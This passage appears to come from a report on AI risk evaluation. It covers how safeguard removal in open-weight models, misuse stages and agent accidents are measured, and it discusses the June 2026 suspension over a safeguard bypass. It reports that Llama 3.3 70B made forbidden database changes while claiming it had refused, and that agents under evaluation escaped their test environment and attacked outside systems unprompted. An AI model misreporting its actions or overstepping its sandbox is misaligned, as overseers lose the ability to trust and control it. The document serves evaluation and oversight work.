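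Testing an outdated model doesn't make a paper's result wrong, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models. They expected papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the leading models than papers with positive conclusions did, but found no clear difference.

### A reporting checklist

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They would have journals reject any paper that doesn't specify the exact model version, whether its claim concerns the best models or a particular tier, or whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences. A separate specification of the checklist uses the model version and evaluation date as the grounds for rejection, and the researchers haven't yet reconciled the two.

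The list below keeps most of their items and adds what a reader needs to compare models of different sizes.

- The exact version of each model, how the evaluator accessed it, and the dates of the tests
- Total parameters, active parameters and training compute, marked as published, estimated or unknown
- The models that the conclusion covers, and any human or other baseline
- Whether the protocol was matched, best-effort or both, and which cost the evaluator held equal
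- The prompts, reasoning setting, sampling settings, tools, scaffold and fine-tuning for each model
- The hours of tuning and number of setups tried for each model
- The token limit, number of attempts, price and duration of a run, with the score at smaller budgets
- The feedback the model received, and how anyone would pick out its correct answer in real use
- How the evaluator chose the tasks, which ones are related, and which they used for development
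- The score in every cell of the grid, with task-level results, runs per task and standard errors
- The number of refusals, unreadable answers, missing runs and runs that hit a limit, for each model
- The ablations, with results for both the small and the large model
- The checks for memorised answers, and how much each model's score changed

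## From measured capability to a judgement of risk

A well-reported evaluation shows what each model can do and how much effort it took to elicit that performance. Someone deciding whether to release, restrict or buy a model needs to know how much harm it would add. The added harm depends on the model's capability, but also on who can get the model, whether it will help them, and what they could do without it.

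### What turns a score into harm

For deliberate misuse, a rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

added harm = attempts × share the model helps with × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

The number of attempts depends on how many people have access and how many copies of the model they can run. The share of attempts the model helps with depends on how inclined it is to help and on safeguards such as filters and account bans. The increase in the chance of success is relative to what the same people could do with textbooks, search engines or another model. Capability scores and legal thresholds based on training compute mainly concern this increase.

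The numbers below are invented, and harm per success is the same in every row.

| Model | Attempts | Share helped | Added chance of success | Added successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on its developer's servers | 1,000 | 1% | 10 points | 1 |
| Small, downloadable | 5,000 | 95% | 1 point | 47.5 |
| Large, downloadable | 1,000 | 95% | 10 points | 95 |

The large model adds the least harm while its developer's safeguards hold and the most once they are gone, although its capability score is the same in both rows. Real cases are more complicated, because the people who get past a safeguard are probably more skilled than average, and one catastrophic success could outweigh thousands of minor ones.

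Some of these factors rise with size and others fall.

| Factor | As size rises | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to help with a harmful task | rises within a family | newer small models can overtake older large ones |
| Refusals by the released model | rose in two families | users can often remove them from open-weight models |
| People who can run it privately | fall | people can rent hardware |
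| Copies that a set of processors can run | fall | mixture-of-experts models run cheaply for their size |
| Advantage over freely available models | usually rises | it may last only months |
| Accidents in ordinary use | fell in one study | the rare accidents may be worse |

The number of copies someone can run follows from the inference rule of thumb. The same processors can produce about ten times as many tokens with a model that has 5 billion active parameters as with one that has 50 billion. This matters most where the harm depends on volume. For example, a small model matched a version of GPT-4o at persuasion when a good judge chose its replies, and someone could use such a model to hold many conversations at once.

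### What safeguards hide

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much more dangerous open-weight models become when someone removes their safeguards. They tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion.

They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge that would be useful for making weapons or attacking computers. The researchers took whichever of the four options the model considered most probable, so a refusal couldn't lower its score. They measured compliance with 1,111 openly harmful requests, using an automated judge to decide whether each reply complied. They then multiplied the two results:

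danger proxy = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the proxy's value after someone removes the safeguards minus its value for the released model.

On biology, the Llama models' accuracy rose from about 55 percent at 1 billion parameters to about 85 percent at 405 billion, with or without safeguards. All the released models except Llama 3.3 70B complied with fewer than 5 percent of harmful requests, which kept the proxy below 0.05. Without safeguards, compliance was as high as 95 percent and the proxy rose with size. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. An evaluator who tested only the released models would have found the smallest and largest Llama models about equally safe.

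The proxy understates differences in knowledge, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose two models score 45 and 75 percent on four-option questions and both comply with 95 percent of requests. Their proxies are 0.43 and 0.71, a ratio of 1.7. But a model that knew nothing would get about 25 percent right, so a better estimate of what each model knows is

share known = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

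This gives 27 and 67 percent, a ratio of 2.5. Without the correction, a model that guessed every answer and complied 95 percent of the time would have a proxy of 0.24. The correction lowers the Llama results from 55 and 85 percent to 40 and 80 percent. By this estimate, the model with about 400 times as many parameters could answer twice as many of the test questions without guessing.

Neither ratio measures how much riskier the larger model is. If a harmful plan needs four separate facts and the user can't check any of them, the two hypothetical models would get all four right 0.5 percent and 20 percent of the time, a ratio of 39. If the user can look up each fact in a textbook, the larger model may add almost nothing.

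The proxy also combines results from different questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy would be too high if a model complied with a harmful request but answered it badly, which could happen. They found a related problem with one of their removal methods, which made replies to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points worse. The loss was smaller in larger models, so for that method the true gap probably grows faster with size than the proxy suggests.

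Two families are too few to establish a general rule, and the five Llama models came from three different releases, so they differed in more than size. The finding about testing is more secure. When users can remove safeguards, a test with them in place can't show how much a larger model adds.

### Keeping knowledge, defence and harm apart

When a score multiplies accuracy by compliance, a change in the score doesn't show which of the two changed. Jailbreak scores have the same problem. *FUSE* reports three stages of misuse separately, and it tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological topics.

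- Knowledge is an ability estimate from multiple-choice questions, calculated with an item response model.
- Defence is how well the model and the filters around it hold up when an automated adversary presses them over several turns.
- Harm is a pair of numbers: how often harmful requests produce no compliant answer, and how usable the content is when the model does comply.

The framework doesn't add these up, because they are in different units (log-odds, points on a marking scale and a percentage). In its tests, a model's result at one stage was also a poor guide to its results at the others. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in defence, and those with strong defences didn't give less usable content when they failed. Correlations between the stages ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, but with only 12 models, the true correlations could be much higher or close to zero.

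An estimate of harm should report how often a model complies and how useful its answers are as separate numbers, because attackers differ in persistence. Suppose model A complies with 2 percent of harmful requests and its answers score 80 out of 100 for usefulness to an attacker, while model B complies with 40 percent and its answers score 20. The average harm score per request is 1.6 for A and 8 for B, so B poses more risk with a casual user who asks once. But someone who asks A 50 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one of its much more useful answers, if the attempts are independent and the account stays open.

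*FUSE* also separates a model's own refusals from requests that the surrounding service silently drops. The rate of silent drops reached 78.6 percent for one model. The protection these drops provide would disappear if someone ran the model privately.

Over 41 months of releases, knowledge rose in every model family, but defence improved in only some. The usefulness of harmful answers stayed within an 8.6-point range. These comparisons are between companies and generations, so they don't isolate the effect of model size.

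Three human experts largely agreed on the defence and harm scores. The automated judge ranked the models in a roughly similar order but scored them 18 to 24 points higher than the experts did on a 100-point scale. It is therefore more useful for ranking models than for deciding whether one has crossed a threshold. Human experts should score the cases near the threshold.

### Accidents can run the other way

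An AI agent with permission to change a company's records can cause harm that nobody intended. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) ran nine models on 20 tasks in simulated customer-service and IT-support software. After each run, a program compared the database with its starting state to find changes that went beyond the task and that nobody could properly undo, such as deleting a record or altering a planned IT change without the required approval.

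| Tasks with damage, out of 20 | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 | Llama 3.1 8B |
| 3 | Mistral Small 24B |
| 2 | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 14B |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b |

The smallest model caused damage in seven tasks, and the four most capable caused damage in one each. Khurdi doesn't claim that capability caused the difference, because the models also differ in family, training data and safety training. The trend depends heavily on the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, since the other eight models each caused damage in only one to three tasks. Ranking the models by active rather than total parameters also changes their order, because gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters, fewer than the 8-billion-parameter model that did worst. All the tasks came from one software environment, and Khurdi designed them to produce damage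 often enough to measure.

The most capable models had more runs than the smallest one, and so more chances to cause damage, which makes their low counts more convincing. But many tasks had only eight runs per model. If a model causes no damage in eight runs, its true rate of causing damage could still be as high as 31 percent (the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval).

The number of damaged tasks also doesn't show how often damage happens. On a task that required approval from a review board, Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs. At that damage rate, a single run would show no damage 84 percent of the time, and an evaluator would need 18 independent runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5 percent. For damage that happens in 1 percent of runs, they would need 299.

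On the same task, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change in 12 of 16 runs while declaring that it had refused. An evaluator who read only its replies would have recorded 12 safe refusals. Evaluators should measure an agent's propensity by what it did to the system.

Together, the two studies suggest that as models get larger, the risk of misuse can rise while the risk of accidents falls. The ability that helps a larger model avoid deleting the wrong record can also make it more useful to someone planning an attack. A company choosing an agent for its help desk might reasonably prefer the larger model, while a developer deciding whether to publish both models' parameters should worry more about the larger one. A single overall risk score would mislead at least one of them.

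Total accidents can also rise even when accidents per task fall. If a large model causes damage one-seventh as often but companies give it ten times as much work, total damage rises. The size of each accident matters too. In one of Khurdi's runs, the Mistral model reassigned 189 cases it should have left alone, and the study's scale still rated the run as low severity.

Capable agents can also cause accidents that weaker ones couldn't. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, describes how agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment in July 2026. The agents then attacked several outside systems, including Hugging Face's, without anyone directing them to. Small models may have more everyday accidents, while the worst possible accident becomes more severe as capability increases.

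### How long until anyone can run it

The harm a closed model could do privately depends on how soon an open-weight model can do the same things. AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed models on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The estimate depends on task length. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

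Lbath and colleagues compared open-weight and closed models in several ways.

| Comparison | Open-weight delay |
|---|---|
| First documented unaided discovery in real software, with most reports correct | about 10 months |
| The same, with reports as reliable as an expert's | about 14 months |
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | about 8 months |
| Release of GLM 5.3 after Mythos Preview reached its partners | 4 months |

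The first two delays are upper bounds, because someone had to use the open-weight model on real software and publish the result before its capability was known. The shortest delay rests on a comparison by Anthropic, in which GLM 5.3 developed complete attacks on browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent.

GLM 5.3 still trails the leading closed models on some tasks. In the Windows study, it found 13 bugs, while GPT-6 Sol found 116. The Decoder also reports that AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found Kimi K3, another open-weight model, far behind the leading US models at developing attacks. The lag therefore depends on the skill and on which closed model is used for comparison. Defenders should plan for a lag of about four months, since overestimating it would hurt them more than underestimating it.

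When people run a model privately, the developer can't apply the monitoring, filters and account bans it can use on its own servers. But private use also lets hospitals keep their data in-house and lets researchers study how the model works internally.

More people can run a model privately if it is small. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion, would take up 568 GB and need eight data-centre processors with 80 GB each. Most people would have to rent those processors from a company that could refuse or report them, but no rental company is involved when a model runs on the user's own computer. Evaluators therefore need to know both when a model with a given capability can be downloaded and when one fits on a home computer. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a gaming GPU suggests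 that the second date may come soon after the first, though that estimate used general benchmarks.

Wider access hasn't yet produced a clear change in recorded attacks. Lbath and colleagues found that organisations published 89,749 records of software flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. But for flaws that soon appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the median delay between publication and listing stayed between 2 and 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026. Attackers may not be using these models at scale, or the catalogue may not capture their attacks. The 2026 median covers only flaws published up to mid-July, before GLM 5.3 came out in August, so it doesn't reflect any effect of the newest open-weight models.

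### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order as the first time the US government had told an AI company to restrict access to one of its models.

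The government said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level capability. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the government's account. It says the demonstration found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask Fable to fix the flaws in a particular codebase, which defenders also do every day. But iTnews reports that in one case Amazon's researchers also got code showing how to exploit a flaw.

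The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and reserved the right to reimpose them. Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong.

Anthropic was right to ask what the bypass let people do that they couldn't already do with publicly available models. But its answer doesn't settle the question, because a demonstration gives only a lower bound on capability. Finding simple flaws in one codebase doesn't show that Fable wouldn't have found difficult ones elsewhere. The government's case was weak too, since Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. A better test would have given Fable with the bypass, Mythos and a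 rival public model the same scaffold and the same set of hard, unpublished flaws to find.

#### The case for assessing whole systems

Riegler and colleagues argue that the order restricted a model because of a finding about the whole system of model, prompt and task. They cite research on AgentFlow, a program that searches for better scaffolds. On 89 computer tasks, publicly ranked scaffolds using the same model scored between 20 and 80 percent. AgentFlow used an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters to find ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, and the vendor confirmed all of them. This took a lot of computing power, 192 GPUs for a week, but restricting the leading closed models wouldn't have prevented it.

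Riegler and colleagues would give whoever assembles a scaffold a duty to assess the resulting system, because that person controls what the scaffold adds and can foresee it. EU law doesn't clearly cover this role. Its one-third compute threshold for modified models doesn't apply to scaffolds, because building one uses no training compute. A scaffold that a company uses only for internal tests may also never reach the market, and many duties begin only then.

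The model's developer would still have a duty to publish its test results as lower bounds, describe the elicitation behind them, monitor use on its own servers, and test a model before releasing its parameters. Independent testers would need access and money to try methods that the developer hadn't.

The proposal has an obvious gap, because attackers won't assess their own scaffolds. Riegler and colleagues accept this and place the duty on people who produce or rely on capability figures. The duty would also need its own filter, or it could burden thousands of people with harmless hobby projects.

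#### The case for restricting models

Limiting access to a model is a sensible precaution if developers can't predict how much more others will get out of it, because the limit can take effect before anyone knows which scaffold will turn out to be dangerous. It also affects people who would ignore a duty to assess. Many would-be attackers lack the skill to build a good scaffold, so denying them the best model may leave them with little capability.

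Riegler and colleagues reply that governments worry mainly about states and organised criminals, who do have the skill, and that published scaffolds soon become available to everyone else. This is only partly convincing, because less skilled attackers can still do serious harm if there are enough of them, and even a short delay helps if defenders repair important software in the meantime.

The delay can be very short, though. By 30 April 2026, little more than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISI had tested a rival developer's model that scored 71.4 percent on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos. Defenders also have to act on what they learn, and Lbath and colleagues found that outside software maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 percent of the flaws reported to them in bulk.

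Riegler and colleagues themselves call restrictions necessary but insufficient, and the evidence supports both restricting models and assessing whole systems. Restricting a large closed model makes most sense while no downloadable model can match its dangerous abilities under similar elicitation. Whole-system assessment is more useful for small open-weight models, including those AISLE tested, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

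Both approaches need a common measure of what a bypass or scaffold adds. After the suspension, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for bypasses that affect cybersecurity. The score depends on how much capability the bypass adds, how broad the gain is, and how easily someone could discover the bypass or use it in an attack. A bypass scores zero if a public tool gets an equivalent result in a comparable setup. The scale would have given both sides in June something specific to test, but someone other than the company whose models are being graded should control the final version.

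### A decision rule

An evaluator can turn a capability result into a decision by setting a level of concern before the test and then adding a margin to the best score:

take precautions if best score + margin for untried elicitation ≥ level of concern

The level of concern is the score at which a model would give the relevant attackers substantial help. Each danger needs its own level, since a biology model can fail every hacking test. The margin covers methods the evaluator didn't try and methods nobody has invented yet. The evaluator can use past experience to help set the margin, for example by checking how much an older, unchanged model's score rose as people developed better scaffolds and fine-tuning methods.

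If the developer can still withdraw the model, the margin has to last only until the next test, but for an open-weight model it has to last as long as people might use the model.

Suppose the level of concern is a score of 60, and better elicitation has typically added 5 points every six months. A large model on its developer's servers scores 52 and will be retested in six months. Adding a margin of 5 points for better elicitation gives 57, which is below the level of concern. A small open-weight model scores 44, but people may use it for two years, so its margin is 20 points and its total is 64. The small model therefore needs precautions before release, even though it is less capable today. If the developer also released the large model's parameters, that model would need the same 20-point margin, and its total would be 72. Gains won't arrive this steadily in practice, so the evaluator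 should report how the decision changes with a larger or smaller margin.

The report should also say who could put in the effort behind the score and the margin. "Two security specialists spent three weeks and $20,000 on tokens, without fine-tuning" is much more useful than "we tested the model thoroughly". A criminal group could probably match that effort and a state agency could exceed it, so the result gives little reassurance about what the agency could do with the model.

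The evaluator should then test the best freely available model with the same effort. If that model does equally well, withholding the new one would prevent little harm. This comparison can be misused, because ten releases that each score 3 points above the last would each look harmless but together raise the score by 30 points. A second comparison, with a baseline from a fixed date, would show the total increase.

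Accidents need their own limit, such as a maximum rate of damage per run. The evaluator should estimate the agent's actual rate from many runs with the permissions it will have in real use. A low accident rate shouldn't offset a high misuse score, because the harms may fall on different people.

The decision should come with a list of events that would trigger a retest.

| Event | What to test again |
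|---|---|
| Someone publishes a much better scaffold or tool | The best-effort score |
| Someone releases a specialised version or useful training data | The score after fine-tuning |
| The price of running the model falls sharply | The score at a larger budget, and who can now afford it |
| Someone reports a new way past the safeguards | How much it adds to what public models can do |
| An open-weight model matches a restricted one | Whether the restriction still prevents harm |
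| The developer adds tools, users or permissions | The accident rate and the likely number of attempts |
| A serious incident occurs | The assumptions that failed to predict it |

If a retest shows that an open-weight model is more capable of harm than first measured, the developer can only warn defenders, because released weights can't be recalled. The developer therefore has to allow a margin for undetected capability in the original decision to release.
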